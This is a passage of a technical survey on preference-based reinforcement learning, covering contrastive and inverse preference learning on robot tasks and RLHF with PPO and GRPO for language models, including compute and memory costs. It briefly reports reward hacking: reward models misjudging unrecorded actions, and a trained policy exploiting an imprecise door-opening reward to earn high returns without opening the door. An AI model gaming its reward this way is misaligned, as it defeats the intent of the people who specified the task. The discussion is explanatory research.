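Acting greedily requires an advantage for each action, but a preference label on a longer segment constrains only the sum of the advantages in it. For a two-step segment, advantages of −2 and 0 fit the label just as well as −1 and −1. On a small grid with many labels, overlapping segments can resolve this ambiguity. It is harder to resolve for a robot, which seldom visits exactly the same state twice.

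Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, measured how much this matters on ten simulated manipulation tasks. They fitted an advantage function to labels on 64-step segments and then trained a policy to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher advantages. One version weighted each action by its own estimated advantage. The other gave every action in a segment the same weight, based on the segment's total:

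| Labels | Network | Weighted by segment | Weighted by action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Simple | 51% | 40% |
| 50 | Transformer | 52% | 44% |
| 500 | Simple | 78% | 67% |
| 500 | Transformer | 78% | 63% |

The figures are average success rates. Both versions train entirely on recordings, so they need no new rollouts. They still need a policy network, because a robot arm's actions are continuous and can't be checked one by one. The recordings came from four policies of different skill, so each segment was fairly consistently good or bad. Taranovic and colleagues expect weighting by action to be more useful when a segment mixes good and bad actions.

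### Reading language-model training as advantage learning

For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far and an action is a complete reply. Labellers compare replies to the same prompt, so each segment is one step long. A model then learns to score replies, and the chatbot is trained to produce replies with high scores. OpenAI used this approach for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, DeepMind for Sparrow, and Meta for Llama 2.

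These systems call the score a reward, but they maximize it one reply at a time and ignore each reply's effect on later turns. This is equivalent to setting the discount factor between turns to zero, which Knox and colleagues consider an unexplained choice for a dialogue. If labellers judge by regret, however, the score already includes a reply's benefit to later turns, so maximizing it at each turn is correct. For example, labellers might prefer a reply that asks a clarifying question because it will make the next answer better.

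This reading doesn't change the code. The two interpretations would lead to different algorithms only if labellers compared exchanges of several turns, or if developers wanted a true reward for planning across a conversation. Knox and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis, and all their experiments are on grids.

The learned advantage function concerns whole replies rather than tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), virtually all implementations set the discount to 1 within a reply because the score applies to the complete text.

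On a grid, the greedy method compares only four numbers. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens, too many for any computer to score. One way round this is to train the model with reinforcement learning to write high-scoring replies token by token. Reinforcement learning, which Knox and colleagues showed to be unnecessary on a grid, is then used to search for the greedy action.

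Best-of-N sampling avoids that training. The model writes N replies and returns the one with the highest score. With N = 16, every answer requires generating about 16 times as much text, and the method can choose only from those 16 replies. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that act over many turns, but uses a second language model instead of a learned advantage to choose among the proposed actions.

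Sampling more candidates does not always improve the result of best-of-N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) warns that errors in the scores of unusual replies can lead best-of-N to select a poor one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that best-of-N makes the best possible use of the scores if they rank every reply correctly. It also shows that in reinforcement learning, a perfectly accurate scorer can produce worse results than a less accurate one.

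## Contrastive preference learning on robot manipulation tasks

A robot arm's actions are continuous, so acting on a learned advantage function requires training a separate policy to find high-scoring actions. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) skips the advantage function and fits the policy directly to the preference labels. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) tests the method mainly on MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm opens drawers, presses buttons and moves objects.

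CPL trains offline, on recordings and labels collected beforehand. Its natural competitor is offline training with a reward model.

### Two-stage offline training

The usual offline method fits a reward model to the labels, uses it to give every recorded step a reward, and then runs an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. Hejna and Rafailov's team compared CPL with P-IQL, a version of this method that runs implicit Q-learning (IQL).

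The main hazard is actions that the recordings don't contain. Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2024), in *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions*, write that the reward model scores these actions unreliably, which can lead to reward hacking, and that having to consider them makes a good policy harder to find.

IQL estimates values from recorded actions only. It fits its value function by minimizing a weighted squared error, which in the CPL experiments gave a weight of 0.7 to actions better than the current estimate and 0.3 to worse ones. If the recordings contain two equally common actions from one state, with estimated returns of 0 and 1, IQL values the state at 0.7, while an ordinary average would value it at 0.5. The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, with more weight on those with a higher estimated advantage.

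P-IQL therefore needs no new rollouts, but it trains a reward model, a Q-function, a value function and a policy, and errors in the reward model carry over to the other three. Someone also has to decide when to stop training the reward model. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, found that stopping too early or too late led to worse policies. Finding the right point usually requires an extra set of labels for validation.

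### Removing the reward model

Inverse preference learning (IPL), the method Hejna and Sadigh propose, keeps the Q-function and drops the reward model. Rearranging the usual training target for a Q-function, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, gives

implied reward = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected value of the next state)

If the van's Q-function gives −5 for a move and the next state is worth −4, the implied reward is −1 (with γ = 1). IPL adds up the implied rewards over each segment and adjusts the Q-function until these totals fit the labels. It trains the value function and the policy as IQL does.

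Preference labels don't determine the additive constant in the reward, so the implied rewards could keep rising, and the Q-function with them. IPL prevents this by penalizing the squares of the implied rewards. Without the penalty, the success rate fell from 58% to 14% on a task in which a robot arm moves a can.

The table gives average success rates on five MetaWorld tasks with simulated labels:

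| Labels | Reward model and IQL | IPL |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 44% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 49% |
| 2,000 | 46% | 55% |
| 4,000 | 60% | 63% |

Most of the gap at 2,000 labels comes from two tasks, pressing a button and sliding a plate, on which the reward-model version did unusually badly. The methods are otherwise close, so IPL's advantage is mostly that it needs no separate reward model. This cuts the number of parameters by 20%, from about 348,000 to 279,000, but saves only about 280 kilobytes at four bytes each. Easier tuning probably matters more, since one setting, the strength of the penalty, replaces all those of the reward model. However, the implied reward and the policy both keep changing during training, and Hejna and Sadigh found that this made learning less stable on some datasets.

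An independent test by Xu and colleagues was less favourable to IPL. They used a million simulated labels on each of nine datasets of simulated walking and running robots. IPL's scores totalled 546, compared with 587 for IQL with a learned reward model and 731 for IQL with the true reward. Their own method, PRC, reached 670 by keeping the policy's actions within a small range of those in the dataset. However, PRC needs fresh rollouts because it trains the policy with PPO or SAC in the environment.

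### Writing the preference loss in terms of the policy

CPL also removes the Q-function and the value function. It relies on maximum-entropy control, in which the agent maximizes the total of

reward − α log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The second term is a bonus for unlikely actions, which keeps behaviour varied, and the temperature α sets its size. With this bonus, the optimal policy π\* no longer always takes the best action. Hejna and colleagues use a result that Ziebart derived in 2010:

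π\*(a|s) = exp(A\*(s, a) / α), and therefore A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a|s)

A\* is the optimal advantage, calculated with the bonus included. If a state has two actions with expected returns of 1 and 0, and α is 1, the state's value is log(e¹ + e⁰), or about 1.31, so the advantages are −0.31 and −1.31. The optimal policy's probabilities are the exponentials of these advantages, 0.73 and 0.27.

Under the regret model, a segment's score is the sum of its optimal advantages. Substituting the log-probabilities gives

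score of segment = α Σ log π(a|s)

The full formula also discounts later steps, but the researchers set the discount to 1. The logistic formula and the cross-entropy loss stay the same. The policy is now the only unknown, so training consists only of fitting the labels. When each segment is a single step and both start from the same state, a version of this loss with a reference model becomes DPO, the direct method for language models.

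The van's two segments show how a label changes the policy. Suppose an untrained policy gives each of the four moves a probability of 25%. Both segments then score 2 × log 0.25, or −2.77, and the model predicts that a person picks each half the time. The label favours the segment that approaches the goal. Suppose training raises the probability of each move in that segment to 60% and lowers the probability of each move in the other to 10%:

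| Segment | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −2.77 | −1.02 |
| Away from the goal | −2.77 | −4.61 |

With α = 1, the difference is now 3.58, the predicted probability is 97%, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.03.

For a robot arm, the policy outputs one action, and the log-probability of a recorded action is its negative squared distance from that output. Suppose the policy's actions differ from those in a preferred 64-step segment by an average squared distance of 0.5, and from those in the other segment by 0.8. The log-probabilities then sum to −32 and −51.2. With the paper's α of 0.1, the scaled difference is 1.92, and the predicted probability of the recorded preference is 87%. Training moves the policy toward the preferred actions and away from the others.

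Using probabilities also solves the problem of the undetermined constant. Adding 0.5 to every log-probability in a state is impossible because the probabilities would then add up to 1.65 instead of 1. Hejna and colleagues use this constraint to prove that whatever CPL learns is the optimal advantage for some reward. They also prove that with unlimited labels from people who judge by regret, CPL recovers the optimal policy for the reward those people have in mind.

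### Why many policies fit the same labels

Real datasets contain far fewer labels than possible combinations of states and actions. Suppose a single state offers three actions, all the labels compare the first with the second, and people choose each half the time. Any policy that gives those two actions equal probabilities fits the labels perfectly:

| Policy | First action | Second action | Third action | Loss | Loss with λ = 0.5 |
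|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with recorded actions | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Prefers the unknown action | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.69 | 1.43 |

The second policy usually takes an action that nobody has recorded or compared. On a robot, such an action could lead to states that the recordings don't cover, where the policy hasn't learned what to do.

Hejna and colleagues adapted the bias regularizer from other work. It multiplies the score of the rejected segment by a number λ between 0 and 1. Lowering the log-probabilities of both segments by the same amount, which previously left the loss unchanged, now raises it, because the preferred segment's score falls more than the rejected segment's scaled score. As the last column shows, this favours the policy that stays with the recorded actions. Hejna and colleagues used λ = 0.5 on MetaWorld.

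Training also began with an imitation phase, in which the policy learned to imitate all the recorded segments. This phase took 200,000 of the 500,000 training steps when the policy received object positions instead of images. It helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The regularizer and the imitation phase both add choices that the basic derivation doesn't need.

### Results on MetaWorld

The recordings came from partly trained policies that were meant to succeed about half the time, although their actual success rates ranged from 16% to 60%. Hejna and colleagues cut the recordings into 64-step segments, made two datasets per task, and used a program to generate all the labels. The dense dataset has 2,500 segments and a label for every possible pair. The sparse dataset has 20,000 segments and 10,000 labels, so each segment appears in one comparison.

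These are the success rates they reported for CPL, as Cho and colleagues list them, next to those of the policies that produced the recordings:

| Task | Recordings | CPL, dense | CPL, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking from a bin | 56% | 80% | 83% |
| Pressing a button | 16% | 25% | 30% |
| Opening a door | 54% | 80% | 78% |
| Opening a drawer | 60% | 84% | 79% |
| Sliding a plate | 34% | 61% | 56% |
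| Sweeping into a hole | 42% | 70% | 81% |

CPL improved on the recorded behaviour in every task. It averaged 67% with the dense dataset and 68% with the sparse one. The dense dataset has about 300 times as many labels but only an eighth as many segments, so a larger and more varied set of recordings may make up for having far fewer labels.

With the sparse data, CPL beat P-IQL and the other offline methods on five of the six tasks. The labels followed the regret model, which CPL assumes, but they should also have suited P-IQL, since Knox and colleagues had found that agents learn quickly from a reward fitted to such labels.

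Dense labels widened CPL's lead. In a separate test on a fixed set of 5,000 segments, adding comparisons improved CPL on every task except plate sliding, while P-IQL sometimes got worse. Hejna and colleagues think P-IQL's reward model was underfitting. They had tuned all the methods with 10,000 labels and kept the same settings when they used more.

The team also compared CPL with PPO, which trained the policy against a learned reward model using 3.84 million additional steps of interaction. Counting those steps, PPO used 25 times as much data as CPL on the dense dataset and four times as much on the sparse one, yet it did not consistently do better. PPO was also hard to tune, because its results depended heavily on the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and the researchers had to force the policy to keep its actions varied.

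### The saving in time and parameters

The best-known cost figures come from a version in which the policy sees 64-by-64-pixel images instead of object positions. Each run took 200,000 training steps on a single Titan RTX graphics card:

| Method | Parameters | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| P-IQL | 9.6 million | 16.5 hours |
| CPL | 2.1 million | 10.2 hours |

CPL therefore took 38% less time. These runs used the sparse dataset, on which the two methods performed about equally well on most image tasks. P-IQL did much better with images than with object positions, probably because randomly shifting the images made the training data more varied. With dense labels and images, CPL still outperformed P-IQL on four of the six tasks and tied on one.

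The time saving may be somewhat overstated. All methods received the same batches of whole segments, even methods that could have trained on smaller batches. P-IQL might therefore run faster in a setup designed for it.

Whole segments also take a lot of graphics memory. A batch of 48 pairs of 64-step segments contains 6,144 images. In colour, at four bytes per value, they take up about 300 megabytes before the network processes them. The 7.5 million parameters that CPL eliminates would take up only about 30 megabytes, or several times that during training, when related quantities must also be stored. Fitting P-IQL's reward model also requires whole segments, but its other networks can learn from single steps. Hejna and colleagues list memory use with long segments as a limitation of CPL.

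Choosing when to stop training also requires a lot of testing. Supervised methods such as CPL can easily overfit, and the reported scores are the highest points of smoothed learning curves. To draw these curves for the runs without images, the team tested the policy in 25 episodes after every 5,000 training steps, or 2,500 episodes per run. This is easy in a simulator, but on a physical arm it would require far more trials than offline training is supposed to need.

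### Results with human labels

Hejna and colleagues also used human labels from an existing benchmark based on recordings of the simulated robots Walker and Hopper. There were 100 labels for each set of recordings that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour, and 500 for each set taken from an agent's training history. On the benchmark's scale, 100 is roughly expert performance:

| Recordings | Labels | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
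|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, with expert behaviour | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, training history | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, with expert behaviour | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, training history | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Preference Transformer is a two-stage method with a much larger reward model. CPL was clearly best on one dataset and clearly worst on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the Walker labels don't follow the regret model closely, because one person labelled them using rules planned in advance.

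With so few labels, CPL also needed an additional network, so in this setting it no longer learns only a policy. The team first trained a model to predict which of two whole segments the person would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs. This model isn't a reward model, because it can't score individual steps, but it still takes time to train.

High scores on these recordings are weak evidence that a method has learned what people want. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier research in which agents achieved high returns on the same benchmark even with incorrect rewards. Baseline scores also depend heavily on who implements the baseline. On Hopper's training history, an ordinary reward model followed by IQL scored 12 in the benchmark's original tests, but 70 when Hejna and Sadigh rebuilt it with more careful tuning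 and more varied training data.

### What the labels would cost people

On MetaWorld, the simulated labeller needed the optimal values to calculate regret. Hejna and colleagues obtained them by training a SAC agent on the true reward until it succeeded every time, so the labels depended on an agent that had already mastered the task. This is reasonable for an experiment, but the comparison of training times leaves out the time needed to produce the labels.

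Labeling the comparisons took some care, even with the true reward. The team changed the tasks to include the goal's position in the policy's observations, because a hidden goal would have made the reward partly random. They also tried four ways of estimating the advantage. These were equivalent in theory but gave different results in practice, so the team chose the one that usually agreed best with the others.

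Replacing this labeller with people would be expensive. For 2,500 segments, the number of possible pairs is

2,500 × 2,499 / 2 = 3,123,750

People wouldn't need to judge every pair, because a complete ranking determines the rest. An efficient sorting procedure takes about 2,500 × log₂ 2,500, or roughly 28,000, comparisons. The times below assume the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues counted for Atari clips:

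| Dataset | Comparisons | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, every pair judged separately | 3.1 million | 4,200 hours |
| Dense, from a ranking | 28,000 | 38 hours |
| Sparse | 10,000 | 13 hours |

The ranking estimate is optimistic because it assumes consistent answers. A single mistake can put a segment in the wrong part of the ranking and mislabel many other pairs. For each task, labeling even the sparse dataset would take a person longer than the 10.2 hours it takes to train CPL on images.

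AI labellers might reduce this cost. *VLP* (2025) tested P-IQL and CPL with 100 labels per task, either calculated from the true reward or predicted by a model that relates video to a written instruction. Both methods did about as well with the predicted labels, and sometimes better. This suggests that CPL can work without a regret calculation, at least on simple tasks such as pressing a button or closing a drawer.

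### Recording which policy produced each segment

Cho and colleagues define regret as depending on the policy behind each segment, and they object that CPL ignores that policy. Suppose a good driver turns left and soon arrives, while a poor driver turns left and gets lost. Labels that reflect the whole journey would favour turning left in the first case and oppose it in the second. An algorithm that doesn't know who was driving may conclude that the result of turning left depends on chance, a problem Cho and colleagues call likelihood mismatch.

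Their method, policy-labeled preference learning (PPL), stores the policy that produced each segment and uses it to correct the score. The score of a step becomes

α [ log π(a|s) − D ]

D is the expected sum, over later steps, of the KL divergence between the recorded policy and π. KL divergence measures how much two policies' action probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical.

Suppose the policy being trained gives a 90% probability to moving towards the goal and 10% to moving away from it, while the poor driver chooses between the two at random. If the driver's first move is towards the goal, its score under CPL (with α = 1) is just its log-probability, log 0.9 or −0.11. The KL divergence between the two policies is 0.51 at each later step. Over five later steps without discounting, D is 2.55 and the corrected score is −2.66. For a driver who follows the policy being trained,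 D is zero and the score stays at −0.11.

The correction moves the policy towards the one that generated the preferred segment and away from the one that generated the rejected segment. Calculating D exactly would require new rollouts from every step of every segment. PPL avoids this by using the rest of the recorded segment as the rollout and averaging over a fixed number of steps. If that number is zero, PPL becomes CPL.

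PPL's additional input is the probability that the original policy gave to its actions. An agent can easily store these probabilities while collecting its own data, but a human demonstrator has none to record. When they are missing, PPL can assume that each segment came from a policy that chose the recorded actions with probability 1. This assumption reduced performance only slightly when the recordings came from policies of similar skill, but much more when their skill varied.

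### A rerun with new recordings

Cho and colleagues first repeated the CPL experiments on the original data with the original code. The results matched except on plate sliding, where success with dense labels was 45% instead of 61%. PPL did about as well as CPL overall, so the correction made little difference on these data.

They then made new recordings for the same six tasks. One set came from policies that succeeded about half the time, and a mixed set added policies with a 20% success rate. Fine-tuning, the simplest method here, imitates the preferred segments and ignores the rejected ones. The table gives average success rates over the six tasks:

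| Recordings | Labels | Fine-tuning | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar skill | Dense | 58% | 63% | 51% | 68% |
| Similar skill | Sparse | 55% | 69% | 51% | 72% |
| Mixed skill | Dense | 43% | 52% | 34% | 57% |
| Mixed skill | Sparse | 44% | 58% | 40% | 66% |

CPL did worse than P-IQL in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset. The largest differences were in picking from a bin. With dense labels and recordings of similar skill, CPL succeeded 22.7% of the time, P-IQL 62.0% and PPL 83.5%. CPL even did worse than fine-tuning in 21 of the 24 cases, which suggests that learning from the rejected segments made the policies worse.

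Several differences from the original experiments may explain the poor results:

- Hejna and colleagues' code removed the steps after a task was complete, so that successful behaviour would not dominate the segments. Cho and colleagues kept those steps.
- Their labels may contain more errors. They didn't retrain the simulated labeller on the recordings it had to judge, a step the CPL team had used to improve its value estimates.
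- They used a smaller policy network and no dropout, a technique that reduces overfitting by randomly switching off parts of a network during training. The CPL team had found dropout helpful for every method.

All the methods in the rerun used the same labels, so label noise alone doesn't explain why CPL fell so far behind. The rerun changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the decline was due to likelihood mismatch. CPL did badly even when the recorded policies had similar skill, where a mismatch between good and poor policies should matter less.

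The labels seem to have followed CPL's definition of regret, which ignores who produced the segment. If so, PPL's success can't come from a more accurate model of the labeller. The correction may have helped mainly by keeping the policy close to good recorded behaviour.

PPL beat P-IQL in 14 of the 24 cases but trailed it on door opening in all four datasets. With dense labels and recordings of similar skill, PPL scored 39% on that task and P-IQL scored 48%. PPL earned the highest return of any method on door opening, yet it often failed to open the door. Cho and colleagues conclude that the task's hand-written reward, on which the labels depend, is imprecise enough for a policy to exploit.

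PPL used about 6.3% as many parameters as P-IQL. An online version used 8.8% as many as PEBBLE and achieved similar success on five tasks with the same number of labels. It also skipped PEBBLE's initial exploration phase. However, it trained for a million steps and needed new labels throughout, so somebody would have to remain available to provide them. The results were also quite sensitive to which pairs the labeller saw.

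### Later comparisons

Taranovic and colleagues used CPL's sparse setup to compare methods on ten MetaWorld tasks. They tested DPPO, another direct method, without the additional dataset it normally uses, and it did worse than every other baseline on every task they tested. A direct method can therefore work without a reward model but still depend on extra data.

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* describes a small test with human labels on two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. CPL learned from people's overall preferences. PreSa, which builds on CPL's loss, learned from preferences about task completion and from labels saying whether each segment was safe. A two-stage method, Safe-RLHF, learned separate models of reward and safety before training a policy. People then judged the resulting driving without knowing which method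 had produced it:

| Method | Task completion, relative to PreSa | Safe behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| CPL | 0.91 | 77% |
| PreSa | 1.00 | 85% |
| Safe-RLHF | 0.87 | 63% |

Both direct methods did better than the two-stage one, but the evaluators saw only ten drives per method for each of three training runs. PreSa's advantage over CPL also required more labelling, with two safety judgements per pair in addition to the single preference that CPL needed.

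## Reinforcement learning with a reward model for language models

Contrastive preference learning needs neither a reward model nor new rollouts. The method OpenAI used for InstructGPT needs both, and producing a rollout means running a network with billions of parameters once for every token. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three stages:

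1. Contractors write good responses to prompts, and GPT-3, which had only learned to predict internet text, learns to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors rank several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learns from the rankings.
3. PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains the imitating model to write responses that score highly, using about 31,000 prompts and no further labels.

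Each ranking covered four to nine responses. A ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons, but they overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled them in with comparisons from other prompts. Keeping all the comparisons for a prompt together prevented the overfitting. It also reduced computation, because the reward model processed each of the nine responses once instead of eight times.

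### One training step with PPO

PPO uses four models: the policy, its frozen starting copy (the reference model), a frozen reward model and a value model, or critic. The value model trains alongside the policy and predicts the score of a response from its beginning. One step goes as follows:

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch. InstructGPT's batches had 512 prompts, with responses of up to 1,000 tokens.
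2. The reward model reads each complete response and gives it one score.
3. The reference model calculates how likely it would have been to write the same tokens.
4. The value model predicts the final score at every point in the response. Comparing these predictions with the actual result gives an advantage for each token.
5. The policy makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, and the value model adjusts its predictions towards the actual results.

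In the simplest version of the fourth step, a token's advantage is the final score minus the value predicted just before that token. Suppose a response scores 1, and the value model predicted 0.4 after the prompt, 0.2 after a weak first sentence and 0.9 after a strong second one. The advantage is then 0.6 for the first token of the response, 0.8 for the first token of the second sentence and 0.1 for the first token of the third, because a good score was already likely by then.

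PPO also limits how far one batch can move the policy. With InstructGPT's setting of 0.2, making a token more than 20% likelier than it was when the policy generated it doesn't improve the training objective further. For a token that had a 10% probability, that limit is 12%. The team split each batch into eight parts, updated the models once on each part, and then generated new responses. Training used 256,000 responses, or 500 batches.

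The quantity PPO tries to maximize is the average, over the responses the policy writes, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Here r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability of y under the policy, and π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the reference model. The second term penalizes the policy for differing from the reference model, and its average is β times the KL divergence between the two models.

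InstructGPT used β = 0.02. Suppose the policy makes each token of a 100-token response 20% more likely than the reference model does. The log of the probability ratio is 100 × log 1.2, or about 18, so the penalty is about 0.36. The policy gains by moving this far only if the response's reward score rises by more than 0.36. Under the logistic formula, people prefer a response with that lead about 59% of the time.

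The undetermined constant that caused problems for the delivery van does little harm here. Each response gets one score regardless of its length, so adding a constant to the reward doesn't favour longer or shorter responses.

### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, count 16 bytes per parameter for a trained model and 2 for a frozen one. The usual breakdown is:

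| Stored for each parameter | Trained model | Frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 bytes | 2 bytes |
| Gradient | 2 bytes | – |
| More precise copy of the weight | 4 bytes | – |
| Two running averages for the optimizer | 8 bytes | – |
| Total | 16 bytes | 2 bytes |
| Total for 7 billion parameters | 112 GB | 14 GB |

If all four of PPO's models have 7 billion parameters, the two being trained need 112 GB of memory each and the two frozen ones need 14 GB each. The total is 252 GB, which is more than three 80 GB graphics cards can hold.

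Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use a value model. The policy generates several responses to the same prompt. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The trained policy and two frozen models need 112 + 2 × 14 = 140 GB of memory, which fits on two cards.

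In exchange, every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a weak first sentence gets as much credit as a strong second one. If all the responses in a group score the same, the group provides no information about which to prefer. In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) write that PPO's value model makes updates less noisy and assigns credit to individual tokens more faithfully. But they report that recent systems for training reasoning often use GRPO, largely because it needs less memory.

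These totals leave out the activations, the intermediate results that training has to keep. They also leave out the memory for generation. To avoid rereading the whole text for every new token, the policy stores

2 × tokens × layers × width

numbers per response, where the width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. For a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token response take about 1 GB at 2 bytes per number. Writing 64 such responses at once takes about 67 GB. Many newer models have designs that reduce this.

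The models can differ in size. The largest InstructGPT policy had 175 billion parameters, but its reward and value models had 6 billion each. By the count above, four models of 175 billion parameters would need 6,300 GB, while this combination needs about 3,260 GB. The larger reward models were also less stable to train. Besta and colleagues suggest other savings, such as storing the frozen models at lower precision, moving them to other machines, or having the policy and value models share most of their layers.

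### The bill for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues give the computing for the largest model in petaflop/s-days. One such unit is a quadrillion operations per second for a day.

| Training | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Imitating written responses | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| PPO, with some pretraining text | 60 | 1.6% |

PPO took about 12 times as much compute as imitation, but both took very little compared with pretraining. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good responses. They also preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

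Much of the 60 petaflop/s-days may have gone to preserving the model's existing abilities. PPO alone made the model worse at some tasks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Making the penalty 100 times as strong did not fix this, so the team mixed ordinary pretraining text into the updates, using eight pieces for every response. If each piece filled the 2,000-token limit, training on this text would have used about 50 of the 60 petaflop/s-days, assuming the usual six operations per parameter per token. The model still did worse than GPT-3 on some of the tests.

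The human side of the bill was a team of about 40 contractors. The researchers chose them with a screening test, trained them, wrote detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. To save money, usually only one contractor labelled each comparison. When several did, they agreed about 73% of the time. (What such labels cost is a separate question.)

The 60 petaflop/s-days cover only the final run. Ouyang and colleagues say that all their data collection and training, including experiments, cost a fraction of what GPT-3 did, but they don't give a total. Reinforcement learning runs have since grown. Besta and colleagues report that training the most advanced reasoning models takes millions of GPU-hours, although much of this training rewards answers that a program can check rather than answers people prefer.

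### Where the computing goes

Besta and colleagues compare PPO, GRPO and DPO by their work, depth and memory. Work is the total number of operations, and depth is the longest chain of operations that must run one after another. Adding graphics cards can spread out the work but can't reduce the depth.

For the work, a useful approximation is that reading or writing a token takes two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If all the models are the same size, each token of a response costs roughly:

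| Task | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the response | 2 | 2 |
| Scoring it with the reward model | 2 | 2 |
| Comparing it with the reference model | 2 | 2 |
| Predicting values | 2 | – |
| Updating the policy | 6 | 6 |
| Updating the value model | 6 | – |
| Operations per parameter | 20 | 12 |

GRPO therefore saves about 40% of the operations, but token-by-token generation dominates its depth, as it does PPO's. To write 1,000 tokens, the policy has to run 1,000 times in a row, since each token depends on the ones before it. The other models can process all 1,000 tokens in parallel. Besta and colleagues conclude that this sequential generation is the main bottleneck of both online methods. DPO trains on existing pairs of responses, so it doesn't have to generate text during training, but it can't try out responses that its dataset doesn't cover.

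Generation doesn't necessarily take up most of the time, though. Li and colleagues timed PPO on a 4-billion-parameter model that was learning to solve mathematics problems on eight A100 graphics cards. Each step used 1,024 responses of up to 5,120 tokens. They compared it with a version in which the value model was already trained and stayed frozen:

| Median seconds per step | PPO | Frozen value model |
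|---|---|---|
| Writing responses | 181 | 176 |
| Recalculating the policy's probabilities | 43 | 42 |
| Predicting values | 38 | 37 |
| Updating the policy | 160 | 156 |
| Updating the value model | 151 | – |
| Other | 6 | 6 |
| Whole step | 582 | 421 |

(The rows don't add up exactly because they are medians.) Writing was the slowest task in both versions. It took 31% of the time in PPO but accounts for only about a tenth of the operations.

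Over 300 steps, PPO took 388 GPU-hours and the version with the frozen value model took 281, or 28% fewer. But obtaining the value model had taken 901 GPU-hours of training and 38 of testing. At 107 GPU-hours saved per run, it would take nearly nine runs to make up for that. The same preparation also produced the policy from which both versions started, so not all of those GPU-hours were extra.

In this run, PPO's reward came from a program that checked the final answer, while the other version used the frozen value model's prediction as its reward. Neither used human preferences, a separate reward model, a reference model or a penalty for moving away from the reference model. If a reward model and a reference model of the same size each added about 40 seconds per step, as predicting values did, PPO would take about 440 GPU-hours. The average success rate over four tests rose only from 40.0%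 to 41.8%, because the policy had already been through 700 steps of PPO.

### Waiting for slow responses

In ordinary synchronous training, the model update can't begin until every response is complete, and responses vary in length. If most responses take one minute and a few take five, many graphics cards sit idle for four minutes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as a common problem in training reasoning models.

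One way to reduce the time cards spend waiting is to score finished responses while the policy is still generating the others. Asynchronous training goes further by having the policy generate the next batch while it trains on the last one. Suppose one group of cards takes 60 seconds to generate and score a batch, and another takes 40 seconds to train on it. If they take turns, a step takes 100 seconds. If they work at the same time, it takes 60, so training is about 1.7 times as fast. *COPC* (2026) measured a speedup of about 1.7 times over synchronous PPO. The saving comes entirely from less waiting, since the number of operations per response stays the same.

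Better scheduling can also help, especially on mixed hardware. *HetRL* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides PPO into six tasks with different hardware needs. The speed of generation depends mainly on how fast a graphics card can read its memory, and the speed of training on how fast it can calculate. The system searches for a good way to assign the tasks to cards of different types and in different places. It processed 3.17 times as much data per second as existing systems on average, and up to 9.17 times as much. The existing systems are designed for identical cards with fast connections, so the gain would probably be smaller on a uniform cluster. The evaluation took 20,000 GPU-hours, about as much as 50 of Li and colleagues' PPO runs.

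Asynchronous training needs a second copy of the policy, because one copy generates responses while the other is being trained. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the second copy adds about 14 GB of memory. The responses also become stale, meaning they come from an older version of the policy. *DORA* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a limit on how many versions old a response may be.

PPO and GRPO can correct for staleness by weighting a response according to how much likelier it is under the current policy than under the one that wrote it. These weights can become extreme. If the current policy makes every token of a 60-token response 5% likelier, the weight of the whole response is 1.05⁶⁰, or about 19. Suppose seven other responses have weights of 1. The effective sample size, which measures how many equally weighted responses would be as informative, is

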